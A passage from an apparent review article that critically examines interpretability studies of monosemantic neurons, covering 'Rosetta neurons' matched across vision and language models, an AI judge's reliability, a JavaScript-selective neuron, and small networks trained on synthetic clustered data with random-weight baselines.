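| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
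| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

The other baseline used trained models but scrambled the inputs to one, so that the correlations compared responses to different text or images. This left roughly 20 to 100 matches. Both baselines are far below half, presumably because neurons within a model are related and a few are the best match for many others.

These results rule out the matching procedure as the source of most Rosetta neurons. They don't show that the neurons are selective, because two models could share a neuron that responds to both dogs and typewriters. To test selectivity, Dravid and colleagues compared Rosetta neurons with the remaining neurons of the same models.

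### Are the matched neurons more selective?

For vision models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all of them. They tested five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 others at each model size. The share judged monosemantic rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

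The same judge rated both groups with the same instructions, so the judge's leniency can't easily explain the gap. It could explain a high rate in either group, because the instructions allow a feature that is hard to name. Layer is a possible confound, since neurons from different layers might differ in coherence whether or not they have a match. Rosetta neurons cluster in the early layers of some models, and the paper describes the other neurons as a random sample but doesn't mention matching them by layer.

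The trend with model size may also arise because a smaller share of neurons have a match in larger models, which makes being a Rosetta neuron a stricter standard. If match quality followed a normal distribution, the best 17 percent of neurons would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 5 percent would average 2.0. If better-matched neurons also tend to be more selective, the Rosetta group would look more selective in larger models even if neurons in general had not changed. But a stricter standard would also slightly raise the average selectivity of the remaining neurons, and in the vision models that average fell. Comparing the same percentage of best-matched neurons at every model size would separate the effect of the stricter standard from a real change in selectivity.

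Language models showed a similar pattern on a different measure. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of the similarities, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few values stand out. A random direction should score close to zero, which gives the measure a rough null baseline. Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. However, the measure describes the tokens a neuron promotes, not the inputs it responds to.

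They also applied kurtosis to the values that enter each neuron's nonlinear step, with similar results for Pythia and OpenCLIP, a family of vision models. Used this way, kurtosis measures how rarely a neuron is active more than whether the inputs that activate it have something in common. A unit that activates at the same strength on one input in 100 and is otherwise silent has an excess kurtosis of 95, whether those inputs show one thing or ten unrelated things.

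### Checking the judge

To test the judge, Dravid and colleagues showed it the top 20 images for random neurons in an OpenCLIP model. For each neuron, they then asked it to pick the activating images from a set of ten new ones, made up of the five next most activating and five from the least activating half. Its accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It found 70 percent of the activating images, and 87 percent of its picks were correct.

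The judge can evidently find patterns that extend beyond the images it has seen, but this doesn't confirm its verdicts on monosemanticity. If a neuron's strongest images were a mix of dogs and typewriters, the judge could call it polysemantic and still predict the next five perfectly. The non-activating images were also easy to reject, because they came from the bottom half, while the activating ones ranked 21st to 25th. Random directions would probably beat guessing too, since people often found themes in the sentences that most activated random directions in BERT.

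The share judged monosemantic fell when the judge saw more images, though it began to level off at around 20. We would expect this if more images give the judge more chances to find an exception. If 95 percent of a neuron's strongest images share a theme, two chosen at random would both fit it 90 percent of the time, but 20 would all fit it only 36 percent of the time. The gap between the two groups held steady, so the comparison is much more reliable than either group's percentage.

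### Two JavaScript neurons

The clearest case of a selective neuron comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Dravid and colleagues searched Pythia-6.9B for neurons whose most strongly activating passages a language model had labelled as JavaScript. They chose one Rosetta neuron and one non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, each with the highest average activation in its group on those passages. They then tested both on a separate dataset containing functions in six programming languages.

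JavaScript made up about 6 percent of the collection. For each neuron, the researchers ranked the functions by average activation and kept the top ones until they had as much code as there was JavaScript. The F1 score was 0.98 for the Rosetta neuron and 0.09 for the other neuron, compared with 0.06 for a random choice. The Rosetta neuron did as well as the whole model did when prompted to name the language of each function.

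Both neurons would have been given the same label, but only one could reliably distinguish JavaScript from similar languages. The other responded to web programming more broadly and favoured PHP, another language common on websites. This test avoids several weaknesses of top-example evidence because it uses known answers, new data and a threshold low enough to include nearly all the JavaScript. However, it covers only one pair of neurons and doesn't test whether the selective one also responds to something outside computer code.

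### Small networks with known clusters

In real networks, a unit may respond to something not on the concept list. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data with a known structure.

In the simplest experiment, each input was a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 clusters. For an input from cluster 7, the seventh number was close to 1, the rest of the first 25 were close to 0, and the correct answer depended only on the 32nd number. The last ten numbers were irrelevant. The network was trained on inputs and answers but not the clusters, so it had to learn which number mattered for each input.

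The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weights were concentrated on the two numbers that matter for one cluster. For a neuron with weights w and cluster c, the score is

S = √(w_c² + w₂₅₊c²) / ‖w‖

and the cutoff is 0.9, which means at least 81 percent of the squared weight. For specialised neurons, they then measured monosemanticity as

M = E_c / (E₁ + … + E₂₅)

where E is the average squared activation on a cluster. A neuron equally active on all clusters would have an M of 0.04.

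The table shows the results for four nonlinear functions. The last two are gated, meaning each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and both sets of weights must pass the cutoff for the same cluster. Active neurons are those that together account for 99.9 percent of the importance, measured by weight size.

| Function | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised neurons with M above 0.5 | Active neurons that meet both standards |
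|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

The percentages depend on how many neurons are active. ReLU has the lowest share of specialised neurons but the highest number, about 610, compared with about 140 for SwiGLU. Weights and activations also need separate tests, because fewer than half of GELU's specialised neurons have most of their activity on their own cluster.

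### Turning the weights at random

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested how many neurons would pass the weight test by chance. They kept each trained neuron's total weight on the first 25 numbers but randomly redistributed it among them, did the same for the second 25, and left the last ten weights unchanged. This control preserves how much a neuron depends on each group of numbers and changes only how the weight is spread within the first two groups. In 5,000 repetitions for each trained network, essentially no neurons passed the cutoff of 0.9.

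The result rules out chance alignment, but it was almost certain in advance because a random direction in 25 dimensions comes within the cutoff of one of the 25 axes only about once in 100 million draws. Spreading the weight over two groups makes a match even less likely. The baseline was more informative in a harder experiment with 50 clusters and a cutoff of 0.7, where about 0.9 percent of randomised ReLU neurons passed, compared with 32 percent of trained ones.

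This control covers only the weights. For monosemanticity, the baseline is equal activity on every cluster, which is too easy for a specialised neuron to beat. A ReLU neuron with equal weights on its two numbers and no bias (the constant added before the nonlinear step) would have an M of about 0.14. Most specialised ReLU neurons are far above that, so they must also have learned a suitable bias or put more weight on the number that identifies the cluster.

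Comparing against random weights also doesn't show why neurons specialise. Well-separated clusters might be enough, or specialisation might require a different rule for each cluster. Training the same network on data where every cluster follows the same rule would help distinguish these explanations. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that ReLU neurons align with single clusters early in training if their initial weights are small enough, even when the clusters overlap. The proof covers a simplified setting with a different rule for each cluster, and it concerns alignment, not monosemanticity.

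The harder experiment is closer to superposition because it had 50 clusters but only 40 input numbers, so the directions for different clusters had to overlap. But 22 percent of active ReLU neurons were still specialised, and 99.5 percent of those had most of their activity on one cluster. Overlapping directions therefore don't force every neuron to be polysemantic, at least when each input belongs to only one cluster and the clusters are far apart. Text and photographs usually don't meet the first condition, because they contain many concepts at once.
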